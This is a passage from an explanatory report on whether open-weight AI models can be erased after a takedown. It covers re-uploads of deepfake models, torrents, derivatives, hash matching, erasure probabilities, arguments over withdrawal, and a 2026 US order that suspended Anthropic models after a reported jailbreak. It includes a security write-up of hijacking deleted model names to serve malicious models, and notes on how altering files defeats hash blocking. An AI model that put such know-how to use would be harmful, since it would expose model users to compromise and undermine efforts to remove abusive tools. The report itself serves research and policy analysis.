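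Deleting everything without warning would have made archiving harder, but people had already downloaded many copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. That averages more than 400 downloads per model, although a few very popular ones may account for a large share.

Hugging Face removed the re-uploads slowly. Its policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but it did little about the models until journalists sent it links. It then removed some of the linked models and left others up, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025. It also left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. According to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*,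 most of those accounts still seemed to exist by June 2026, but some or all of their content was gone. Many similar tools remained, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted prominent people in and around politics.

The company faced only limited legal pressure. Sharing nonconsensual sexual images is illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. By June 2026 the UK had passed such a ban, but it had not yet taken effect.

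Blocking files by content hash was a stricter option for Hugging Face than waiting for reports. Civitai identifies each model by such a hash, and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included these hashes. A hub with that list could block identical files even if they had innocuous names. Wagner and Cetinic describe a similar service for intimate images, StopNCII, which gives participating platforms hashes so they can detect and block the pictures. Hash matching would fail against anyone who altered a file slightly, but it would make bulk re-uploading more work. There is no public sign that Hugging Face used it on the Civitai models.

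### Models that may have disappeared

Wagner and Cetinic conclude that harmful models can "migrate rather than disappear". That is true of the roughly 5,000 that 404 Media found. The other 45,000 are the best candidates for a large group of models that a removal actually eliminated. Many probably survive in private collections or on sites that the reporter did not check, and volunteers were still uploading models when the article appeared. But some may have been downloaded by only a few people, and if they all deleted or lost their copies, those models could be gone for good.

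In a smaller case from 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. One of the company's founders justified a removal partly by citing the site's rule against impersonation without consent, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. The removal of the Xi models may still have worked, since 404 Media did not report any surviving copies, though it did not rule them out either.

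Most disappearances attract no attention. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 repositories, of which 95, or 0.2 percent, had become inaccessible by the end of the study. The same share of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories would be about 6,000. Some owners may only have renamed their models, and the study did not look for copies of the rest.

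The well-known cases are therefore a biased sample. Journalists wrote about WizardLM 2 partly because copies had spread, and people spread them because the model was good. A mediocre model that ten people downloaded before its owner deleted it would leave no news story, mirror or forum complaints. The well-known cases show that removals have repeatedly failed when many people wanted the model, but not that every removed model survives.

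Searching for missing models isn't enough to correct the bias. A search can show that there is no public copy in the obvious places, but it can't distinguish a completely successful removal from one that left a copy on somebody's hard drive, which the owner could upload years later.

The table lists the cases with known times first, from shortest to longest. It includes Miqu for comparison, although nobody is known to have tried to remove it.

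| Case | Time online before removal | Who acted | What they removed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 2, 2024 | A few hours | Microsoft | Its own pages | Re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face; OctoAI's hosted version |
| LLaMA, 2023 | About 3 days from the leak to the first requests; over 2 weeks for GitHub | Meta, through Hugging Face and GitHub | Some copies of the weights; 403 repositories with a download script | Torrents, private copies and later re-uploads |
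| Files with malware, 2026 | 3 to 7 days for the two with a trojan; unknown for the others | Hugging Face | All five repositories | Downloaded files; one identical file on another hub |
| VibeVoice, 2025 | About 11 days | Microsoft | The large model and text-to-speech code | Community copies, including one repackaged for Transformers |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | About 22 months | Runway | Its own page | Mirrors, private copies and derivatives |
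| Models of real people, 2025 | Varied | Civitai; later Hugging Face, in part | At least 50,000 models on Civitai; some re-uploads | Over 5,000 on Hugging Face in July 2025; the rest uncertain |
| GLM-5.3 hacking version, 2026 | Unknown | Hugging Face | One derivative | Similar models, some from the same uploader; copies of the removed one uncertain |
| Xi Jinping singing models, 2023 | Unknown | Hugging Face | Several voice models | Unknown |
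| Miqu, 2024 | Not removed; still online after more than a year | Nobody | Nothing | The leaked files and many derivatives |

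## How do copies of a model survive a takedown?

A takedown notice goes to a website, so it doesn't affect copies on users' own machines, on other sites under other names, in torrents or inside derivative models. Once a thousand people have a model, it is very unlikely to disappear completely unless nearly all of them delete it or something makes many of them lose it at once.

### Local caches

Programs usually cache the models they download, so many users have a copy they never decided to save. It remains until they clear the cache or get rid of the machine.

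Companies also keep copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use about 1,500 open language models, points out that a large deployment may count as a single download if a company saves the weights on its own machines and never downloads them from the public page again. Cloud services may also cache weights for their customers. Repeated automated downloads, on the other hand, inflate the count, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer therefore can't tell from download figures how many copies exist.

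Users of a hosted model have no copy of its weights to keep after a takedown. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a project to collect machine-written text for language research. The project generally didn't sample open models, because researchers could archive the weights and generate text later. It was too late to sample the original GPT-3, a hosted model that is "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have the weights, but outsiders have no copy to run.

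### Re-uploads under new names

Anyone with a cached copy can re-upload it to a hub, and the new page can attract a large share of the original's users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranked the models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, and two of the top ten were re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main mirror received 2.4 percent of downloads of new models, second to DeepSeek-R1's 2.8 percent, and the Comfy-Org archive received 1.1 percent. The study counted at most one download per user per day, so automated requests inflate these figures less than they inflate the totals on Hugging Face's pages.

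Most re-uploads have nothing to do with takedowns. People routinely quantize a new model or convert it to other formats, then publish the result under their own accounts. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis of activity on its site, the site had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba's own Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If Alibaba deleted everything on its own pages, more than 99 percent of those conversions would remain.

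Models also spread to other hubs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied "uncensored" language models, which lack safeguards against harmful requests. It identified 11,598 on Hugging Face and found that 33 percent had spread to five other leading platforms. A takedown notice to Hugging Face would not have affected those copies. The models were still available on Hugging Face, so the copying was ordinary distribution rather than an attempt to evade a removal.

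### How torrents work

A torrent doesn't depend on any single website. To create one, a program cuts the model into pieces of equal size and computes a content hash for each. At 16 mebibytes per piece, for example, the 235 gigabytes of LLaMA would make about 14,000 pieces. The program writes the hashes, file names and sizes into a short description, then hashes that description to produce the infohash, which identifies the torrent.

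The people sharing a torrent are its peers, and a peer with every piece is a seeder. A downloader collects pieces from different peers and can start uploading the first ones before receiving the rest. The downloader's software checks each piece against the torrent's list of hashes and discards any that don't match, so people can download a model from strangers and know that they have exactly the files the torrent describes.

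Peers still need a way to find each other. Originally they relied on a tracker, a server that kept a list of their addresses, and shutting it down could leave new downloaders unable to find any peers. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes an alternative called a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the users' own computers.

Each computer in the directory has a random ID number from the same range as the infohashes. It keeps the addresses of peers for torrents whose infohashes are close to its ID. A search works as follows:

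1. The downloader's program compares the infohash with the IDs of the computers it already has on file, and contacts the closest ones.

2. Each of them replies with the addresses of peers for that torrent if it has any. Otherwise it replies with the addresses of computers whose IDs are closer still.

3. The program repeats this until it can't find a closer computer.

4. It then adds its own user's address to the entries on the closest computers, so that later downloaders can find that user too.

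To measure how close two IDs are, the program lines them up in binary and writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result, read as a binary number, is the distance. Real IDs have 160 binary digits, but in a four-digit example, 1011 is at a distance of 0001, or 1, from 1010 and at a distance of 1000, or 8, from 0011.

Programs replace contacts that stop responding, so the directory keeps working as computers join and leave. Measurements in 2013 put the number of simultaneous users at 16 to 28 million. The file-sharing site The Pirate Bay shut down its tracker, which was the most heavily used, after the directory made it unnecessary.

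With the directory, a downloader needs only the infohash, which fits in a short line of text called a magnet link. The program looks up the peers, downloads the description from them and checks it against the infohash. When a website deletes a magnet link, fewer people come across it, but the peers still have the files, the directory still has the peers' addresses, and anyone who saved the link can post it elsewhere.

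### When a torrent dies

A torrent stops working when at least one piece of the file is missing from every peer. This can happen without legal action, because people finish downloading and close the program. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (2009) found that in 86 percent of torrents, the file became unavailable once the last seeder had left. In the other cases, the remaining peers presumably had all the pieces between them.

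Of the 46,227 torrents in the study, 17,568 (38 percent) lost all their seeders within the first month, and 72 percent of those had none after five days. The data are old and cover files of every kind, so the rates for AI models today could be quite different. A famous leaked model probably keeps its seeders longer than an average file, but people may delete large models to free up disk space.

A torrent with no seeders is weak evidence that the model is gone. Someone who stopped sharing the files months ago may still have a complete copy and can start sharing it again under the same infohash. The copy doesn't need to have come from the torrent, as Shawn Presser showed when he shared the LLaMA files he had downloaded from Meta's servers.

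### Derivative models

A model that someone has quantized, merged or trained further usually contains a full set of weights, so it keeps working if the original disappears. An adapter, however, needs the original model to run. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most models that generate text or images now rely on efficient methods such as adapters, and that adapters were more common for Stable Diffusion 1.5 than for version 1.4. Withdrawing a model with many adapters would stop new users from running them, but would also give those users a strong reason to look for a mirror of the model.

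A popular model can have more derivatives than its developer could check by hand. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 people had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Constellation Research quotes the August 2026 analysis, which put the Qwen total at 151,448 and growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. At that rate, if Alibaba ever tried to remove them all, it would face about 6,000 new ones each month.

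These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. The company may have used a looser definition or included models on other sites. Lambert and Brand exclude copies that were only repackaged to run locally, because there are so many that they would distort the figures for new models.

Laufer and colleagues found that some model family trees on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. Further-trained models are much more likely than quantized ones to have descendants, so a quantized copy is usually the end of its branch. Information about the original also tends to get lost. A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the derivative had a different license.

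These studies can miss many relationships between models, because Laufer and colleagues counted only the links that uploaders had recorded. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face have a recorded parent. Some of the rest are originals, but others are derivatives that nobody could find by following the records.

### What hash matching misses

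Comparing content hashes finds exact copies of a withdrawn file, such as the infected file that was still on a second hub, even if they have been renamed. This method produces almost no false matches, and the developer only has to send each hub a list of hashes, not the model itself.

A content hash doesn't show how similar two different files are. Changing a single weight produces an entirely different hash, and quantization, merging and further training usually change many weights. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the bytes and therefore the hash. A search for the hashes of the leaked Miqu files would have missed the 16-bit conversion and everything people made from it.

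Comparing the weights directly works better, since a derivative's weights usually still resemble the original's. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a method for determining which of two related models descends from the other, using other models from the same family as "witnesses". When the researchers quantized every model in three families to 8 bits, the method identified all three original models and the direction of all 37 parent-child links. For merges of two models from the same family, it correctly identified the merge as a descendant of the family's original about 96 or 97 percent of the time with one witness, and at least 97.5 percent of the time with every available witness.

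The method couldn't identify which models had gone into a merge, and it needs the weights in a standard format, so a hub would have to convert many quantized files before comparing them. It would also have many models to compare. *Spanner*, which proposes another way of tracing descent from weights alone, counted 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face in November 2026. Düzgün's malware scan that month covered every public model on the site, so checking them all is possible, but looking for hidden code in a file is simpler than comparing billions of weights.

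It takes less work to start from known models and follow their recorded connections to others. Lin and colleagues found their 11,598 uncensored models this way. They began with 1,218 known examples and some labeled datasets, mapped the recorded connections among 17,104 models, and trained a program to infer which others were uncensored. All 84 of the finds they tested were uncensored. A hub could probably adapt this method to search for a withdrawn model's derivatives, but it would work poorly when uploaders leave the records blank.

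None of these methods can find a copy on somebody's laptop. A hub can compare only the files it has, so better matching would help find public copies but not private ones.

### How likely is complete erasure?

Private copies are also hard to eliminate, as a simple probability model shows. If *N* people hold copies and each independently deletes theirs with probability *c*, the chance that no copy survives is *c*<sup>*N*</sup>. The expected number of surviving copies is *N*(1 − *c*).

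If 1,000 people have a model and each is 99 percent likely to delete it, about ten copies should remain, and the chance that all of them delete it is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.00004. For an even chance, each person would have to be about 99.93 percent likely to delete it. The table shows how quickly deleting every copy gets harder as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Chance of erasure if *c* = 90% | If *c* = 99% | If *c* = 99.9% | *c* needed for an even chance |
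|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% | 99.93% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.005% | 99.993% |

A 90 percent chance of deleting each copy is optimistic. American vehicle recalls repair about 65 percent of affected vehicles on average. If each copy of a model had the same chance of being deleted, independently of the others, the chance of erasing a model with ten copies would be just over 1 percent.

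The top rows still matter because most models are obscure. According to The AI Wire's summary, 85.6 percent of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems or from people who deleted the files long ago, so a fair number of these models may have only a few copies. An owner who takes one of these models down could well erase it entirely without meaning to.

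Assuming that every holder is equally likely to delete the model makes erasure look easier than it is. The chance of erasing every copy is the product of the holders' individual probabilities of deleting theirs, and for a given average, that product is highest when the probabilities are equal. If even one of 1,000 holders will never delete the model, the chance of erasure is zero.

Assuming independence can mislead in the opposite direction, because one event can remove many copies. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 copies are on a hub that deletes them all. If each holder of the remaining 100 private copies is 99 percent likely to delete, the chance of erasing every copy rises from 0.004 percent to 37 percent. In practice, a hub probably holds only a small share of the copies, since each of its copies may have been downloaded thousands of times.

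A single event, such as a frightening discovery about the model or a law with heavy penalties, could also change many holders' minds at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that makes each of the 1,000 holders 99.99 percent likely to delete their copy, and that otherwise each remains 99 percent likely to do so. The average probability of deletion barely changes, but the chance of complete erasure rises to about 9 percent. A developer who wanted to erase a model would therefore do better to look for something that affects all the holders than to persuade a few more of them individually.

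People who still have a model after a takedown can make new copies. If ten people have it and everyone with a copy gives it to one new person each week, 1,280 people will have it after seven weeks. A public download link, like the one in Presser's script, can spread copies much faster.

In the long run, a model's survival depends on whether people copy it faster than they lose copies. If they make copies twice as fast as they lose them, and each copy's fate is independent, the line descending from any one copy has a 1 in 2 chance of eventually dying out. For ten surviving copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 percent. If people lose copies faster than they make them, as could happen when interest fades, even a model that survived a takedown will eventually disappear, however many copies there were at the start, although this could take many years.

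### Archives that copy models in advance

Some people now save models before anyone tries to remove them. LibreAGI, a members-only archive, shares open-weight models by torrent. Members earn credit for keeping models available, and they earn four times the basic rate for a model with only one copy left, which gives them more reason to keep the models most likely to vanish.

*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, examined its public catalogue. On November 30, 2026, it had 33 entries totaling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Thirty were from the Qwen family, and 23 were models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse requests. The recorded hashes for all 33 matched those of the originals on Hugging Face.

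LibreAGI's torrents are set up to stay out of the public directory, so outsiders would struggle to download anything while the archive is running. The torrents therefore depend more on the archive's own tracker than ordinary torrents do. To compensate, LibreAGI publishes the description of each torrent, which someone else could use to reconnect the members if the site closed. This would work only if members had kept the files, and the public catalogue doesn't show how many copies exist.

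The archive accepts only models that are publicly available under certain open licenses, so it would have rejected LLaMA and Miqu. A developer would have little legal ground to demand the removal of most of its models. However, the license labels aren't completely reliable, because four entries were labeled Apache 2.0 even though, according to their original pages, the base model's license applied.

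*LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) lists two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, which offer models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Another project, darsay, helps people coordinate which models to archive and track who has a copy, but users transfer the files manually. Its website hosts no weights, so a takedown notice to the site could remove a model's listing but not the model itself.

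It is too early to tell how well these archives will work. The Internet Archive's first record of LibreAGI's site dates from November 1, 2026, and the site has no information about who runs it. On December 1, all 30 Hugging Face pages linked in its catalogue were still open to anyone, so LibreAGI had not yet preserved a model that was no longer available from its original page.

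## If copies survive, what does a withdrawal still change?

A withdrawal mostly affects people who don't have the model yet. They have to look for a mirror, and some will give up or never learn that one exists. People who already have a copy can keep using it. Withdrawals also burden lawful users, whose software may break and who may obey restrictions that others ignore. Whether a withdrawal does more good than harm depends largely on how much misuse comes from people who would give up easily, and no published study appears to have measured that for an AI model.

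### Who stops using a withdrawn model?

People who run models on their own machines often don't upgrade their software, even when upgrading would protect them. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. For each of five known security flaws, only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the addresses with a vulnerable version were later upgraded. The software in use did get safer, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer versions.

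These owners were probably more careless than most, since they had left their servers open to strangers. Also, half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so the researchers had little time to see an upgrade. Even so, upgrading was free and in the owners' interest. A developer who asked the same people to delete a model that worked well would give them less reason to act.

Many researchers kept using training datasets after the creators had withdrawn them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarizes a study of three retracted image collections, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three remained available through file-sharing sites and derivative datasets, and published papers used them hundreds of times after the retractions. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people were still downloading MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs,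 from an academic torrent site.

There is slight evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that used the dataset after its withdrawal, and reports only four in December 2022. The two counts may have used different search methods, and researchers may simply have moved to newer data.

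Those papers came from named researchers with employers, reviewers and reputations to consider. Some may not have known about the retractions. Others may have seen no instruction to stop using the datasets, since the licenses didn't address the problems that led to the withdrawals. Runway's explanation for deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5, that it was retiring unmaintained models, likewise gave cooperative users no instruction to stop using their copies.

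### The case for withdrawal

David Thiel, who found links to child abuse images in LAION's index, praised the cleaned version but told ABC News that the next step was to stop distributing the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. The campaigners who wrote in IEEE Spectrum wanted hubs to remove any model trained on abuse images or able to produce them, and to refuse to host it again unless someone rebuilt it without the abuse material.

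One reason to withdraw such a model is to reduce the number of new abuse images. But the campaigners also argued that even harmless uses of the model revictimize the children whose pictures it was trained on. If so, a company should stop supplying the model even if others still distribute copies. This argument doesn't apply to models that were trained on clean data but could still produce abuse images, which might include many general image generators. For those models, the case for withdrawal depends on whether it would reduce harm.

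A withdrawal might still make a difference even if copies survive, judging by Alan Woodward's distinction between what determined criminals can do for themselves and what a hub offers to everyone. Stokel-Walker reports that Woodward called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it took one click to get, but only 50 would if it took an afternoon. Removing the easy download would stop 950 of them even though the model was still available. This would prevent 95 percent of the harm if each person would have made one fake nude picture of an acquaintance, but it might prevent very little if most of the harm came from a few skilled criminals among the other 50. Withdrawal is therefore probably more useful against sexual deepfakes, which many people make casually, than against serious cyberattacks.

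Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how a removal can add friction, because it took away both a browsable catalogue of celebrity models and a leaderboard for their makers. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded at least one model labeled "celebrity" before the ban, an average of 12 each. Wagner and Cetinic criticized the leaderboard as an incentive to produce more.

The re-uploaded copies on Hugging Face were harder to find. 404 Media reported that their generic names kept them out of searches for a celebrity, so users had to know about a separate website that the archivists had built. Anyone who did could enter a deleted model's name, old address or content hash there and get links to its mirrors in minutes.

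This is good evidence that the ban made the models less visible, but it doesn't show how far use fell. Nobody has published download counts for the mirrors to compare with the 15 million downloads on Civitai. It is also unclear how many people switched to models the removals missed. In May 2026, an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often use for models that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, and found more than 29,000 results. One of the terms was "realistic", so the total surely includes many innocent models, but the result suggests that casual users still had plenty of alternatives.

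Removing a single model does even less if a similar one is available from the same account, as happened with the GLM-5.3 hacking model. To deter casual misuse, a hub has to remove most of the substitutes too. Determined users are harder to deter. The Civitai archivists, for example, had a chat group with hundreds of members and a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

### The case against withdrawal

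The most common objection to a withdrawal is that people who follow the rules lose access while everyone else keeps it. *Runaway LLaMA* raised it against Meta's takedowns. The objection is weaker when a model has an irrevocable license, because users can lawfully download a mirror. Some organizations may still refuse to run a stranger's copy or avoid a model that its developer has disowned.

Withdrawal can also make research harder to repeat, as has happened with hosted models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 papers on language technology that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. As of June 2026, 71.6 percent of the papers had used at least one model version that its provider had since retired or marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent had used one that was already shut down. For 1,348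 papers, every closed model used had been shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service.

Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models, mostly commercial ones, in biomedical papers. Of those mentions, 41.6 percent involved a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

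*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) points out that researchers can run an archived copy of distributed weights indefinitely. This weakens the objection that withdrawing a model prevents researchers from repeating experiments. If copies survive well enough to make a withdrawal useless against misuse, they usually survive well enough for researchers to repeat an experiment, so critics can't rely fully on both complaints.

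Researchers would still need to find the right copy, which depends on how precisely the original paper identified the model. In Dong and colleagues' data, only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. If papers on open-weight models are equally vague, a later researcher may not know which of several mirrors to use. A content hash in the paper would let them check which copy matches.

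Withdrawals may also reduce outside scrutiny. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) argues that removing open datasets leaves companies using similar private ones, which may have the same faults and which researchers can't inspect. Thiel could examine LAION's index because it was public. If publishing a dataset or model leads to an embarrassing withdrawal, the next developer may decide not to publish. Developers could instead give access only to approved researchers, but Meta had tried that with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within days.

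Finally, withdrawal breaks software that downloads the model automatically, as it did when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5. This mainly affects lawful users, since somebody making abuse images with a saved copy doesn't need to download the model again.

### How LLaMA's license shaped lawful work

Meta never withdrew LLaMA, but the leak created the situation that critics of withdrawal worry about. From March 2023 anyone could get the weights, but people who respected the license could use them only for noncommercial research and could not freely share them. Careful developers dealt with this in three ways.

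Stanford's solution was to publish everything except the weights. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alpaca* how they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to follow instructions. They started with 175 human-written examples and used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight rented chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the students who built it, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model won 89 times.

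The Alpaca team released its data and training method but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also banned commercial use, citing LLaMA's license, OpenAI's rules against building competing models, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. Holding back the weights gave little protection against misuse, because anyone with the leaked LLaMA could follow the published method for about $100. The team had more control over its online demo, which it later shut down for everyone because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

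Vicuna was another model trained from LLaMA, and its developers published only the differences between the two models. The first version, released on March 30, took this form "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the documentation for FastChat, the software project that distributed Vicuna.

Vicuna had the same structure as LLaMA, so each of its weights corresponded to one of LLaMA's. The published file contained the difference between each pair. If a LLaMA weight was 0.50 and Vicuna's was 0.53, the file contained 0.03. A user who already had LLaMA could add the two files together to get Vicuna's weights. FastChat supplied a program that did the addition, which needed about 60 gigabytes of memory for the 13-billion-parameter version.

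The differences couldn't run as a language model on their own. Publishing them seemed to respect the license because it didn't give LLaMA to anyone who lacked it, and users were supposed to get the original from Meta. Alpaca's weights eventually came out as differences too, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

The method had two weaknesses. It worked just as well with leaked weights, which were identical to Meta's. Anyone who had the finished Vicuna could also subtract the published differences from it to recover LLaMA, apart from small rounding errors, so the method protected LLaMA only until somebody published a finished copy of Vicuna. The method was also legally uncertain, since Meta could have argued that the differences were derived from LLaMA because they were calculated from its weights.

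FastChat dropped the precaution on June 22, 2023, when it published complete weights for a new version of Vicuna still based on the original LLaMA. Its documentation doesn't say whether Meta had agreed. The problem largely disappeared for later versions, because on August 1, two weeks after Meta released Llama 2, FastChat published a Vicuna based on that model.

A third group set out to replace LLaMA altogether. In April 2023 the AI company Together and several partners, including the Stanford center behind Alpaca, launched RedPajama. They wanted a model that businesses could use and a more transparent training process. They began by rebuilding LLaMA's training data from the description in Meta's paper. The result had about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), close to LLaMA's 1.25 trillion. It included less code from GitHub, with 59 billion tokens compared with Meta's 100 billion.

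Willison (2023) saw the number of projects already using LLaMA despite its license as a sign of strong demand for an open alternative. The leak may even have helped RedPajama, one such alternative. Together's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) lists LLaMA's weights being "readily available for comparison" as one reason for choosing the model as a target.

Two researchers at Berkeley then used the RedPajama data to train their own version of LLaMA from scratch. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original, averaging 0.55 to the original's 0.53 on the tests reported in OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*. The new model's Apache 2.0 license allowed commercial use, and users no longer needed Meta's weights.

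LLaMA's license therefore affected lawful developers, but mostly by making them duplicate work. RedPajama's first models needed 3,072 chips from a US government supercomputing program, even though anyone willing to ignore the license could download LLaMA by torrent. The restriction also encouraged people to create an equivalent model on terms that nobody can revoke. That is a bad outcome if a developer restricts a model because it is dangerous rather than for commercial reasons.

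### Attackers can take over deleted names

Deleting a model can also expose its former users to attack, because their programs keep requesting it under the same account and model name. If the owner deletes the account, an attacker can register the account name, upload a malicious model under the old model name and wait for those programs to download it.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that Google's cloud service Vertex AI still offered several models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Itay Saraf and Ofir Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed the model on Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment in which it ran. The same attack worked on Microsoft's cloud service Azure AI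 Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

Programs that request a deleted model get an error, which may alert the model's users. The danger is harder to notice if the owner has moved the model to a new account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects programs from the old address to the new one, so they keep working. But if the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs receive the attacker's model with no interruption.

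Hugging Face had known about this problem since at least 2023, when the company Legit Security reported a version of it. Hugging Face responded that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models after a name change, according to The Information. But Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* describes an old account name, sberbank-ai, that the automatic system had missed even though its models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked that name manually after the report.

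Google began checking daily for abandoned models after Saraf and Balassiano contacted it in February 2025, and it now prevents users from deploying those models. They also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in their September article they describe no equivalent fix by either company and warn that the risk "still exists".

A developer can avoid this risk by deleting the model's files but keeping the account, since nobody else can register a name that is in use. It could also leave a page explaining the withdrawal, which would help the cooperative users who want to know what to do.

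Users can protect themselves by telling their software to accept only a specific version of a model, or by keeping a copy in storage they control. Saraf and Balassiano recommend both. Keeping a copy is sensible, but each company that does so creates another private copy that a recall would have to reach.

### Old models lose users anyway

Even when use falls after a withdrawal, the withdrawal may not be the cause. Trišović tracked the use of 62 language models in more than 108,000 scientific papers, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose after release, peaked and then declined. The peak came about four years after release for models from 2019, two years for those from 2022, and 18 months for those from 2023.

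The study defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays at or above half its peak. Lifespans were about 23 percent shorter with each later year of release. At that rate, if a typical 2019 model lasted four years, a typical 2023 model would last about 17 months. The pattern was much the same for open-weight and closed models.

Downloads seem to slow with age too. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that total downloads of several DeepSeek models rose steeply after release and then began to level off. It suggests that better models were drawing users away, but didn't test that explanation.

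If use of image generators rises and falls as it did for the language models of 2022, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was near its peak when Runway deleted it, and downloads would soon have fallen anyway. In that case, the mirror's lower download counts are weak evidence that the deletion reduced use. A better test would compare mirror downloads of a withdrawn model with those of a similar model of the same age that stayed online.

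Such a test would still provide little evidence about misuse, which may not decline at the same rate as ordinary use. Scientists switch to new models because the new ones are more capable, but someone who wants to make abuse images may prefer an old model because its developer did less to prevent that, and may keep using it long after others have switched.

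## Can a government order released weights to be recalled?

In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's two most capable models offline within hours. This was possible because Anthropic had never released the models' weights. A government can also tell a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, and the European Union can fine a developer that ignores a request to recall one. But no government has found a way to make the thousands of people who have downloaded a model delete their copies.

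### The order that switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. It gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On June 12, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

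The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off all users to exclude foreigners.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The two sides disagreed about whether a shutdown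 was justified, but Anthropic was clearly able to carry one out.

The department relied on export control law, which requires a license to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, as a Harvard Law Review blog essay explains. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes such a letter as a way to impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

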